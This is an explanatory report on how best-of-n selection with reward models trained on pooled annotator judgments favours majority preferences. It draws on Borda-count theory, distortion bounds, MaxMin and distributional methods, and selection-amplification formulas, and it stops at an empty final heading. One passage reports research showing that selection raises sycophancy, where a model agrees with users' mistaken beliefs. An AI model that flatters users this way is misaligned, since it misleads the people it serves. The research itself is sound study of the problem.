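# Whose preferences win when best-of-n selection uses a pooled reward model

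## How best-of-n selection and pooled reward models work

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. The system samples n responses to a prompt, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Developers train the reward model on human comparisons of responses so that it can rate the quality of any response with a single number. The people who make these comparisons often disagree about what a good response looks like, but developers usually pool their judgments before training, so the system uses the same scoring to choose responses for every user.

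### From comparisons to a selected response

Given the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", a language model writes two responses, and an annotator, usually a paid contractor, marks the better one. Annotators repeat this for other prompts until the developer has thousands of labelled pairs. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected around 21,500 pairs for *WebGPT*, a question-answering system at OpenAI. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen response may be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the other one.

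The developer then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of being preferred. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap affects the probability, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it.

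To build the reward model, developers typically take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the annotator's order.

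After training, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen. When a user asks a new question, a language model, called the base model, generates n responses. They differ because the base model picks each word partly at random. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) formally defines best-of-n as drawing n independent responses from the base model and returning the one with the highest reward. When n = 1, the user gets an ordinary response from the base model.

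Suppose n is 4 and the candidates score 0.3, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.4. The user receives the second one, and would also have received it if it had scored 5 or 0.91, because the rule depends only on the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which response is selected. The size of the gap between two scores therefore does not affect the choice, although in the Bradley–Terry formula it carries all the information about how divided the judges are. Under that formula, a gap of 0.2 between the top two candidates means that about 55% of judges would prefer the winner and 45% the runner-up. The user still receives only the winner, and a larger n makes such outcomes even more lopsided.

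### Three uses of the same step

Developers apply this scoring and picking in different places, and the names for it are not consistent.

When the selected response goes straight to a user, the method is best-of-n selection in the strict sense. The base model's parameters don't change, but answering takes more computation because the system generates n responses to deliver one. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert writes that chat products often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, which use extra computing power on each query. Lambert names no product, and this use is harder to document than the uses in training.

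In rejection sampling, the developer generates many responses to each of a set of prompts, scores them all, and fine-tunes the language model on the high scorers. According to Lambert, successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. With multiple prompts, the developer can keep either the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across the whole collection. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four responses to each, the overall ranking keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another. The overall ranking is also less justified, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and their choices do not determine how a score on one prompt relates to a score on another.

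Reranking reorders an existing list of responses by score, usually to return the top one. The responses can come from any source, including several different models. *GRAM* (2025), a paper on general-purpose reward models, treats best-of-n as a form of reranking, distinct from fine-tuning a language model against the reward.

The literature uses these labels inconsistently. Nakano and colleagues used "rejection sampling" for picking the answer that a reader sees, and some developers now use "best-of-N" for picking training data. In this report, "rejection sampling" always means picking training data, and "best-of-n selection" always means picking the response to return.

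### Systems that have used it

WebGPT, from December 2021, is the best-documented early case. It was a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web and write answers with citations to questions from a Reddit forum. Nakano and colleagues sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers, depending on the size of the model, and kept the one with the highest reward score. Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its answers without selection 68% of the time. After reinforcement learning against the same reward model, which is much more laborious, they preferred its answers 58% of the time. These percentages are win rates, which measure how often judges prefer a response to a reference response, usually counting ties as half.

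A few months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described how Anthropic showed best-of-n responses, most often with n = 16, to the crowdworkers labelling its data. A reward model trained on earlier labels selected these responses, and the conversations produced about 54,000 further comparisons. Meta used rejection sampling for its open-weight Llama models. In *Llama 2* (2023), only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates, and Meta then trained the smaller models on the selected responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically drew 10 to 30 candidates per prompt.

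Newer training recipes still use this step. *Command A* (2025) describes in detail how Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, applied it. Near the end of training, in a phase meant to align tone and style with human preferences, Cohere generated four responses per prompt, ranked them with its reward model and fine-tuned on the top ones. For its multilingual data, it collected responses from all of its specialised models, scored them with internal reward models and kept the best. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also treats building training sets by rejection sampling as a normal part of developing a language model.

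Some theory helps explain why such a crude rule persists. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n selection with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, as long as the reward model ranks most pairs of typical responses in the same order as the true reward. The proof assumes that a single true reward exists. That may be harmless for a factual question with a checkable answer, but when annotators split on a question of taste, it is unclear whose reward would be the true one.

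### What "pooled" means

A pooled reward model is a single reward model trained on the merged judgments of all annotators. The standard training loss uses the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the annotator's identity. A developer may well record who labelled what for payment or quality checks, but training doesn't use that record. The merged labels then work much like ballots under the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

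Developers often discard the strength of labellers' preferences as well as their names. Anthropic's labelling interface let crowdworkers say how strongly they preferred a response, but the company dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight. Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" and "better" into one category. Cohere kept more, deriving some labels from the strength of the preference, but it also relabelled about four million lower-quality comparisons with an ensemble of existing reward models, so those labels no longer represent any particular person's preference.

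Merging matters because annotators often disagree. Nakano and colleagues measured 73% agreement between pairs of their own labellers, even after giving them a long instruction document and a paid trial period. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and found that they agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time on average, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Some of this disagreement surely comes from carelessness or from responses too similar to tell apart, but some likely comes from stable differences in what people want. In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects that current practice treats all of it as noise. Neither group is mistaken when, in one of Gârbacea's examples, some users want a concise definition of a technical concept and others want a detailed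 explanation with examples.

### Which majority

If merged labels work like votes, it matters whether "majority" means most of the people, most of the labels, or the largest demographic group, because these differ in real datasets.

In the WebGPT project, five contractors supplied around half of the data, although a single agency had provided 46 contractors. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. A few fast workers can therefore influence the reward model more than everybody else combined. For example, if 60 annotators like detailed answers and label 10 pairs each, while 40 like short answers and label 30 pairs each, the smaller group supplies 1,200 of the 1,800 labels, and the reward model will tend to favor short answers.

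In this report, an annotator group is any set of annotators who share a pattern of preference, whether or not they share a demographic trait. A taste for short answers, for example, need not follow age, sex or nationality. Unless a sentence states otherwise, the majority group is the one that supplies the larger share of the labels, and the minority group supplies the smaller share. The majority group need not be a demographic majority. Gârbacea notes that preference datasets mostly come from English-speaking, Western and educated annotators, who are a minority of the world's population and may be a minority of a product's users.

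### The running example

A recurring example in this report has 100 annotators, of whom 60 want short answers and 40 want detailed ones. Each annotator labels the same number of pairs, so 60% of the labels come from people who want short answers. Every pair contains one short answer and one detailed answer, both accurate, and annotators always choose the kind they want. Gârbacea uses the same proportions for a split between people who like direct responses and people who like caveats, and predicts that a model trained on the merged preferences will optimise for directness.

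In the merged dataset, 60% of labels favour the short answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of short answers. A developer could widen that gap before training by combining several annotators' labels into a majority vote. Cohere did this for its data on software tool use, settling each comparison by a majority vote of at least three annotators. If three people drawn at random from the 60/40 population voted on each pair, the short answer would win about 65% of the comparisons, and the dissenting labels would be discarded. Majority voting may be sensible for tool use, where answers are more clearly right or wrong than they are for length. For matters of taste, it leaves the minority underrepresented in the training data.

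Gârbacea's claim that an aggregated reward model cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split seems too strong for a single pair of responses, because unanimity produces a large gap in scores and an even split produces a gap near zero. But merged labels do hide whether people disagree with each other or each person's own choices vary. If the 100 annotators were replaced with 100 people who each pick the short answer 60% of the time and the detailed one 40% of the time, the merged labels would look the same, and the fitted gap would again be about 0.41. A system that always returned the short answer would then give each person the answer they choose more often. In the running example, the same system would give 40 people the answer they reject every time.

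## What a pooled reward model learns when groups disagree

In the running example, the majority wins because annotators compare only two kinds of response, and 60 labels outnumber 40. Real preference data cover many more kinds, so the largest group can lose. The scores depend on both how many annotators are in each group and which responses the developer asks them to compare.

### Scores follow the Borda count

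*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies how hidden context affects a reward model's scores. Hidden context is anything that influences annotators' choices but never reaches the reward model. The most important example here is an annotator's identity, because pooling removes it from the data.

They proved that Bradley–Terry training on merged comparisons ranks options by their Borda count. If there are m options, and p(a,b) is the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins, then the Borda count of a is its average rate of beating another option:

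$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score.

The reasoning is short. Training ends when no small change to any score would lower the penalty. With the Bradley–Terry penalty, this happens when each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(c))}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

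The left side adds up the predicted probabilities that a beats each of the other options, and the right side adds up the actual rates. Adding one half to both sides counts a as having tied with itself. The left side is then the number of wins the formula predicts for a score of r(a) against all the options, including a. That set is the same whichever option a is, so a higher score always means more predicted wins. An option with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score.

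This equation uses only totals, so an option can make up for losses to one rival with wins over another, regardless of which annotators supplied the wins.

With just two options, ranking by Borda count is the same as majority voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary company whose assistant helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training steers the assistant away from the subject. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college. As an invented example, suppose that seeing the information leaves 80 of 100 users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20 better off by 20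 points each. Including it would add 320 points of benefit overall, but users would vote against it 80 to 20.

### How a third answer changes the winner

Suppose the annotators in the running example compare three answers instead of two. Answer a is short, b is detailed and well organised, and c is detailed but rambling. The 60 people who like short answers rank them a, b, c. The 40 who like detail rank them b, c, a. Each cell below shows how often the row's answer beats the column's answer.

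| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (short) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b (detailed, organised) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| c (detailed, rambling) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

The reward model gives b the highest score, although 60 people put a first and a beats both rivals by 60 to 40. Solving the equations above gives b a score about 0.31 higher than a's, so the model predicts that 58% of judges prefer b to a, when only 40% do. No three scores can reproduce all three rates, and the scores that fit best overall put a and b in the wrong order.

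Without c, only the 60/40 comparison is left and a wins. The result therefore depends on an answer that nobody ranks first, because everyone prefers b to c while only the majority prefers a to c. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same source, b overtakes a once c makes up more than a fifth of the responses. Two developers with identical annotators could therefore rank a and b in opposite orders because one of them used a base model that rambles more.

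The minority's win depends on what the third answer is and on annotators reporting their preferences honestly. If the third answer were short and clumsy, and everyone preferred a to it, the averages would be 0.8 for a and 0.4 for b, and the majority would win by more than before. With the original third answer, a would also win if 21 of the 60 people who like short answers pretended to prefer c to b, because b's average would drop just below 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of the Borda count, and that pooled training inherits it.

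Actual reward models also violate the theorem's assumptions, because the same parameters score every response and the scores can't be set independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) analysed reward models that compute a score as a weighted sum of a response's features. This describes the last layer of a typical reward model if the rest stays fixed. Adjusting a weight to fix one pair then shifts the scores of all other responses with that feature. They proved that, under this restriction, Bradley–Terry fitting can rank one response below another even though every annotator prefers it, which the Borda count would never do. Bradley–Terry fitting can also miss a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when some choice of weights would produce that ranking. The proof uses constructed examples, so it doesn't show how often this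 happens in practice, but it does mean that the Borda count is an idealisation of real training.

### Direction without intensity

In the Pell Grant example, high-income students outnumber low-income students, and the labels don't record how much each side cares. A more balanced group of annotators would help with the first problem but not the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two populations. In the first, half of the users gain 3 points from a response and half lose 1, so the average gain is 1. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the average loss is 1. Both populations split evenly when they compare the response with an alternative worth 0 to everyone. An algorithm therefore can't distinguish the two populations using these comparisons, however many it gets, and will rank the response wrongly for at least one of them.

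They also show that an option's Borda count equals the average percentile at which people rank it among all the options. A person's favourite answer ranks first whether it is much better than the next one or only slightly better. In a three-option example much like the one above, the losing option had a higher average value than the winner (6 versus 2.8), and a majority preferred it to each of the other two options.

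Pooled training usually does rank options by average benefit if people's opinions of each option vary around the average independently and in the same way for every option. This condition may be roughly true of careless mistakes, but it clearly fails for the Pell Grant, which divides users far more than an answer about application deadlines would. However, giving more weight to intense preferences is not obviously safe, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

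### Distortion

So far, we have assumed that annotators always choose the option they prefer. Real people are less consistent, especially when they barely care, so their choices could partly show how strong their preferences are. If 95% of a group's choices go one way, that group probably cares more than one that splits 55 to 45.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much this trace can help. In their model, each user values every response somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses x and y according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

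$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

Here u is the user's valuation, and β controls how closely choices follow it. With β = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, but if the values differ by only 0.1, the user picks the better one 62% of the time. The distortion of a training method is the highest average value any system could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means some population gets a third of the value it could have had.

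Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5 and about 20% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so a wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. Yet the average value of a is about 0.20, against 0.08 for the others. If every user contributes one anonymous comparison, no method can find a except by luck. The lowest distortion any method can guarantee is roughly β/2, or about 2.5 here. Several comparisons from each user could in principle reveal more, but only if the developer keeps track of which labels came from the same person.

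Methods differ in how close they get to this limit. Gölz and colleagues compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a pooled reward model, with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. The goal of Nash learning is a way of responding that no other beats more than half the time. The comparison also included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons between responses, without a reward model. In their setting, DPO gives the same results as RLHF.

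| Method | Free to return any response | Must stay close to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, and at most on the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The exponential case arises when the responses compared in training are very different from what the base model writes. Suppose almost all comparisons involving a or b are against a popular response c. Their scores then mostly reflect how they do against c, and a few enthusiasts can push b above a even though a has a far higher average value. This does no harm while the system can return c. But if the base model almost never writes c, and training isn't allowed to move it far, the choice is between a and b, and RLHF picks b. Gölz and colleagues did not study best-of-n selection, but it could fail in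 the same way, since it also has to choose among responses the base model writes. They leave open how bad RLHF can get when the compared responses come from the base model, which is probably the more common arrangement.

Nash learning does better on average value, but average value is a different goal from fairness between groups. In the example with the short, organised and rambling answers, it would return the short answer every time, because that answer beats both of the others. Adding or removing the rambling answer would no longer change the result, and the 40 people who like detail would never get the kind of answer they prefer.

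### Pooling two standards in equal shares

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real language models. They used Anthropic's dataset, in which some labels mark the more helpful response and others mark the less harmful one. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the other standard, so that the prompt would no longer reveal which standard applied. Then they trained one reward model on each standard and one on the mixture, and tested all three on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content.

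The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time. The pooled model was roughly in the middle, at 25.1%, which is a poor compromise for people who care about safety. Pooling reduced accuracy on helpfulness much less. On ordinary prompts, the pooled model matched helpfulness labels 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the model trained on helpfulness alone.

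They propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of possible scores for each response. A response with conflicting labels should get a wide range. When they ranked responses by the bottom of the range, the best version ranked the harmful response higher only 13.4% of the time, and its helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%.

### A shrinking minority

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on how far a pooled reward model must be from the one that would suit a particular group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the labels shrinks. With two groups in a 10:1 ratio, the bound is ten times as high for the minority as for the majority.

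A second bound extends this to the language model that a developer trains against the reward. The printed proof drops a square in its last step, so the bound should be weaker than stated, but it still supports the same qualitative conclusion. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which is a little grand, since it is unsurprising that no single set of scores can perfectly suit two groups that want different things. The result is useful because it shows how the loss depends on each group's share.

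Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with opposite tastes. One group wanted responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They trained a single reward model on different mixes of the two groups' choices and measured how often it agreed with each group.

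| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the harm to the minority occurs at the first step, to 2:1, where the reward model already does slightly worse than a coin toss for them. At 10:1, it picks the minority's rejected response 58% of the time. The majority gains about six points at 2:1 and nothing after that, so the minority's later losses don't improve the reward model for anyone else.

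A developer might not notice any of this. The last column gives both groups equal weight, but a test set normally has the same mix of annotators as the training data. With the groups weighted 10:1, overall accuracy would be about 0.69, practically the same as with equal groups.

Another experiment used preferences that don't conflict. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained to write film reviews. The majority, with 80% of the labels, wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length. The minority, with 20%, wanted short reviews and didn't care whether they were positive. After training against a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. This result is in some ways more worrying than the accuracy figures, because the minority lost out even though short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups.

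Chakraborty and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each group, then improving the language model for whichever group is worst off, a method they call MaxMin. It requires a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator, but not group labels. The algorithm alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retraining each reward model on its assigned annotators' choices. In one test, it had sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds. With MaxMin training, GPT-2 wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

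They repeated the comparison on Tulu 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, using three pairs of opposed groups. GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers against the original model's from each group's point of view. Each cell shows the majority's win rate and then the minority's, in per cent.

| Training | Simple / expert | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
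| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| MaxMin | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

At 10:1, all three minorities would have been better off with the original model. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so a difference of two or three points means little, but the minority's decline appears in all three pairs. The fair comparison for MaxMin is the 1:1 row, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of annotators for that method. Compared with that row, the minorities gain between 2 and 8 points under MaxMin, which is less than the table first suggests.

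These win rates come from language models trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, not from best-of-n selection. The accuracy figures are more relevant to best-of-n selection, which would use the same kind of reward model. If that model ranks most pairs against the minority's wishes, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger pool of candidates is unlikely to help the minority. The simulated groups are also simpler than real ones, since few real annotators insist on unfriendly answers.

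### When the minority is too small for its own reward model

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) reran the film review experiment with smaller minorities, down to 1% of the data. With MaxMin, the two groups' results were nearly equal only once the minority share reached about 20%. The original experiment used exactly 20%, so it tested MaxMin at about the smallest share where it works well.

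MaxMin trains each group's reward model only on that group's labels, and the bound on the model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. For a group with 1% of the labels, the bound is therefore about ten times as large as for a model trained on all of them. Focusing on the worst-off group doesn't help much if that group's reward model is inaccurate.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose that the groups share part of the reward model. This part is trained on everyone's labels to learn which features of a response matter to people in general, and each group's labels then determine how much weight that group gives to each feature. In their tests on reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this improved win rates over MaxMin by up to 20%, and the advantage was clearest when the minority was small. The approach depends on the groups caring about some of the same features.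 A group that cares about features nobody else does would still have to supply nearly all of the relevant data itself.

Neither method uses a single pooled score during training. A developer could also apply the worst-off rule when choosing among finished responses, as described in the section on scoring each group separately.

### Confident scores on split pairs

If developers could tell from pooled scores where annotators disagree, they could at least treat those cases with more care. In theory they should be able to, because when annotators split evenly between two responses, the model should give both nearly equal scores.

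Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, checked this using two datasets for which they had each annotator's label. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Verbosity was the most common cause in a sample of these splits, contributing to 38% of them in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%. The running example's split over length is therefore quite realistic.

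They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using either the majority vote on each pair or every individual label. For each test pair, they converted the score gap into the probability that the reward model gives to its own favourite. These are the averages for MultiPref:

| Test pairs | Trained on majority votes | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 |
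| Annotators call it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Annotators split | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Annotators split, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The reward models were about as confident on split pairs as on agreed ones, and slightly more confident where both sides felt strongly. Training on every label lowered their confidence on split and agreed pairs alike. So in practice, Gârbacea was largely right that pooled scores don't distinguish agreement from division.

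Majority votes remove the dissent before training, so the first column is unsurprising. The second is harder to explain. It may be that a reward model, which has to judge a new pair from its text alone, learns what tends to win much more easily than what tends to divide people. The samples are small, with 127 agreed pairs and 178 split ones in MultiPref. In HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less confident on split pairs, at 0.722 against 0.751 with majority votes.

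Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores predicted that annotators would disagree, using a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, their reward models scored 0.458 when trained on majority votes and 0.438 when trained on every label, both slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400. A model that predicted both an average score and a spread for each response reached 0.615 and was just as accurate at predicting which response annotators preferred. Training this model required several people's separate judgments of the same pair, which public preference datasets had usually merged into one label or never collected.

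## How selection turns a small lead into a near-certain win

In the running example, 60% of annotators prefer short answers, and pooled training gives short answers a score about 0.41 higher than detailed ones. Selection makes the outcome much more one-sided than 60/40. If the base model writes short and detailed answers equally often and the system draws four candidates, it returns a short answer 94% of the time.

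### Two styles and one score

Suppose every response in the majority's style scores higher than every response in the minority's style, and the base model writes the majority's style with probability p. The minority's style can win only if all n candidates are in that style, which happens with probability (1−p)^n. The chance of selecting the majority's style is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| How often the base model writes the majority's style | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
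|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 59% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |

A base model that mostly writes what the minority wants gives the minority little protection. In the second row, four out of five of the base model's responses are in the minority's style, but best-of-16 returns a response in that style only 3% of the time.

The size of the majority doesn't appear in the formula. If 51% of annotators preferred short answers, the score gap would be about 0.04, and if 90% did, it would be about 2.2. In both cases short answers score higher, so best-of-4 returns one 94% of the time. A 49% minority would therefore get its preferred style no more often than a 10% minority would.

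Developers may not notice this from the usual measure of how far selection has moved a model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Many papers calculate it for best-of-n as log(n) − (n−1)/n, or about 1.84 for n = 16. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula is only an upper limit. Their first example has two equally likely outputs, one with a higher reward, as in the top row of the table. The true divergence there never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes. A fairly small divergence can therefore mean that half of the base model's output has disappeared.

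### When other qualities compete

Real scores also depend on qualities such as accuracy, organisation and tone, so a very good detailed answer can outscore a mediocre short one. The size of the majority then matters again, because a smaller majority produces a smaller style bonus, which is easier to overcome.

Suppose these other qualities add a normally distributed amount to each score, independent of style and with a standard deviation of 1. The base model again writes both styles equally often, and n is 16. The first column below gives the share of annotators who would choose the short answer if the two answers were otherwise equally good.

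| Prefer short answers | Score gap | Short answer selected, style alone | Short answer selected, with other qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | over 99.9% | 52% |
| 60% | 0.41 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 90% | 2.20 | over 99.9% | 99% |

A narrow majority wins nearly every time only if the candidates differ mainly in style. This may be roughly true of simple questions that the base model always answers correctly, where the answers vary in little except length and tone. It is less likely for difficult questions, where the candidates differ a lot in quality.

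*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes this kind of contest between correct and incorrect answers, but its mathematics applies to any two classes of response with different score distributions. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the advantage of the class with the higher average grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the averages multiplied by √(2 log n). This growth is slow. With a 60% majority, going from 16 candidates to 1,000 raises the short answer's share from 67% to only about 79%.

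If the spreads differ, the class with the wider spread eventually wins as the number of candidates grows, even with a lower average, because a larger pool contains more extreme scores and the wider distribution supplies more of them. Detailed answers may well vary more than short ones, since they have more room for both insight and error. Suppose their scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, with the average still 0.41 below that of short answers. The system then returns a short answer about 55% of the time with 16 candidates, half the time with about 60, and only 36% of the time with 1,000. Yano and colleagues' formula for the crossing point gives about 8 candidates here, but they offer it only as a rough scale.

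A minority can therefore benefit from a large n if its preferred style occasionally produces responses with very high pooled scores. But at the values of n that developers usually report, the gap in average scores still has a large effect on which style wins.

### The covariance rule

An exact rule covers all of these cases. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved it for any trait that can be expressed as a number. The trait g might be a response's length, or it might be 1 if the response contains an apology and 0 if it doesn't. Let U be the response's reward quantile, meaning the share of the base model's responses that score no higher. Then

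$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]=n\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\,U^{\,n-1}\right)$$

The left side is the change in the trait's average after selection. The covariance on the right is positive if the trait tends to occur in responses with a high U^(n−1), and negative if it tends to occur in those with a low U^(n−1).

A candidate whose score is at quantile U wins if the other n−1 candidates all score lower, which has probability U^(n−1). Since any of the n candidates could be the winner, selection multiplies a response's original probability by n·U^(n−1). These multipliers average 1 across the base model's responses, so the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with the multiplier. The proof assumes that the top score is never tied.

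For n = 16, the multiplier is about 0.0005 for a response at the median, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 13.8 at the 99th. The top tenth of responses supplies 81% of the winners. How common a trait is among the winners therefore depends mostly on how common it is among the highest-scoring responses, and the average score of responses with that trait can be a poor predictor.

As an invented example, suppose 10% of a base model's responses include a worked example, which a minority of users particularly likes. Responses with worked examples make up 20% of the top tenth by score, 5% of the next 40%, and 12% of the bottom half. With n = 2, selection slightly reduces their share, from 10% to 9.6%. With n = 16, it raises their share to 17%, so a developer who tested only small values of n would wrongly expect selection to reduce it.

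Shapira and colleagues used the rule to study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then ran best-of-n on a different language model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

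This is good evidence that a tilt in the scores predicts which way selection will shift behaviour. But the measured tilt may not be due entirely to agreement. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, and the instruction to support the user could also have produced a more encouraging tone, which reward models may score higher whether or not the response agrees with the user.

The proof also applies to traits other than sycophancy. For a trait that an annotator group prefers, such as brevity or formality, the rule gives the change in how often that group gets it. The trait can also be the group score, a reward estimate for that group alone, in which case the rule gives the group's average gain or loss from selection.

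A similar rule applies to reinforcement learning that keeps the language model close to the base model. Shapira and colleagues show that, at the ideal solution, the multiplier for a response is proportional to e^(βr), where r is its score and β is the strength of the training. Here the size of the gap between scores matters, even with only two styles. If the base model writes both equally often and β = 1, majorities of 51%, 60% and 90% get their style exactly that often. With β = 5, they get it about 55%, 88% and over 99.9% of the time. Stronger training therefore also exaggerates a lead, but a narrow lead grows much less than a wide one.

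Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can nevertheless give nearly the same results. Yang and colleagues proved that, for long responses, best-of-n approaches the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL limit of log(n), which is about 2.8 for n = 16. They assumed that the model generates each word independently and that the reward adds up word by word. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends this result to models whose next word depends on earlier ones. The simplest example has only two fixed scores, but rewards that add up over many words vary smoothly between responses, so the calculations with competing qualities are probably the better guide to training.

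### When a minority gains

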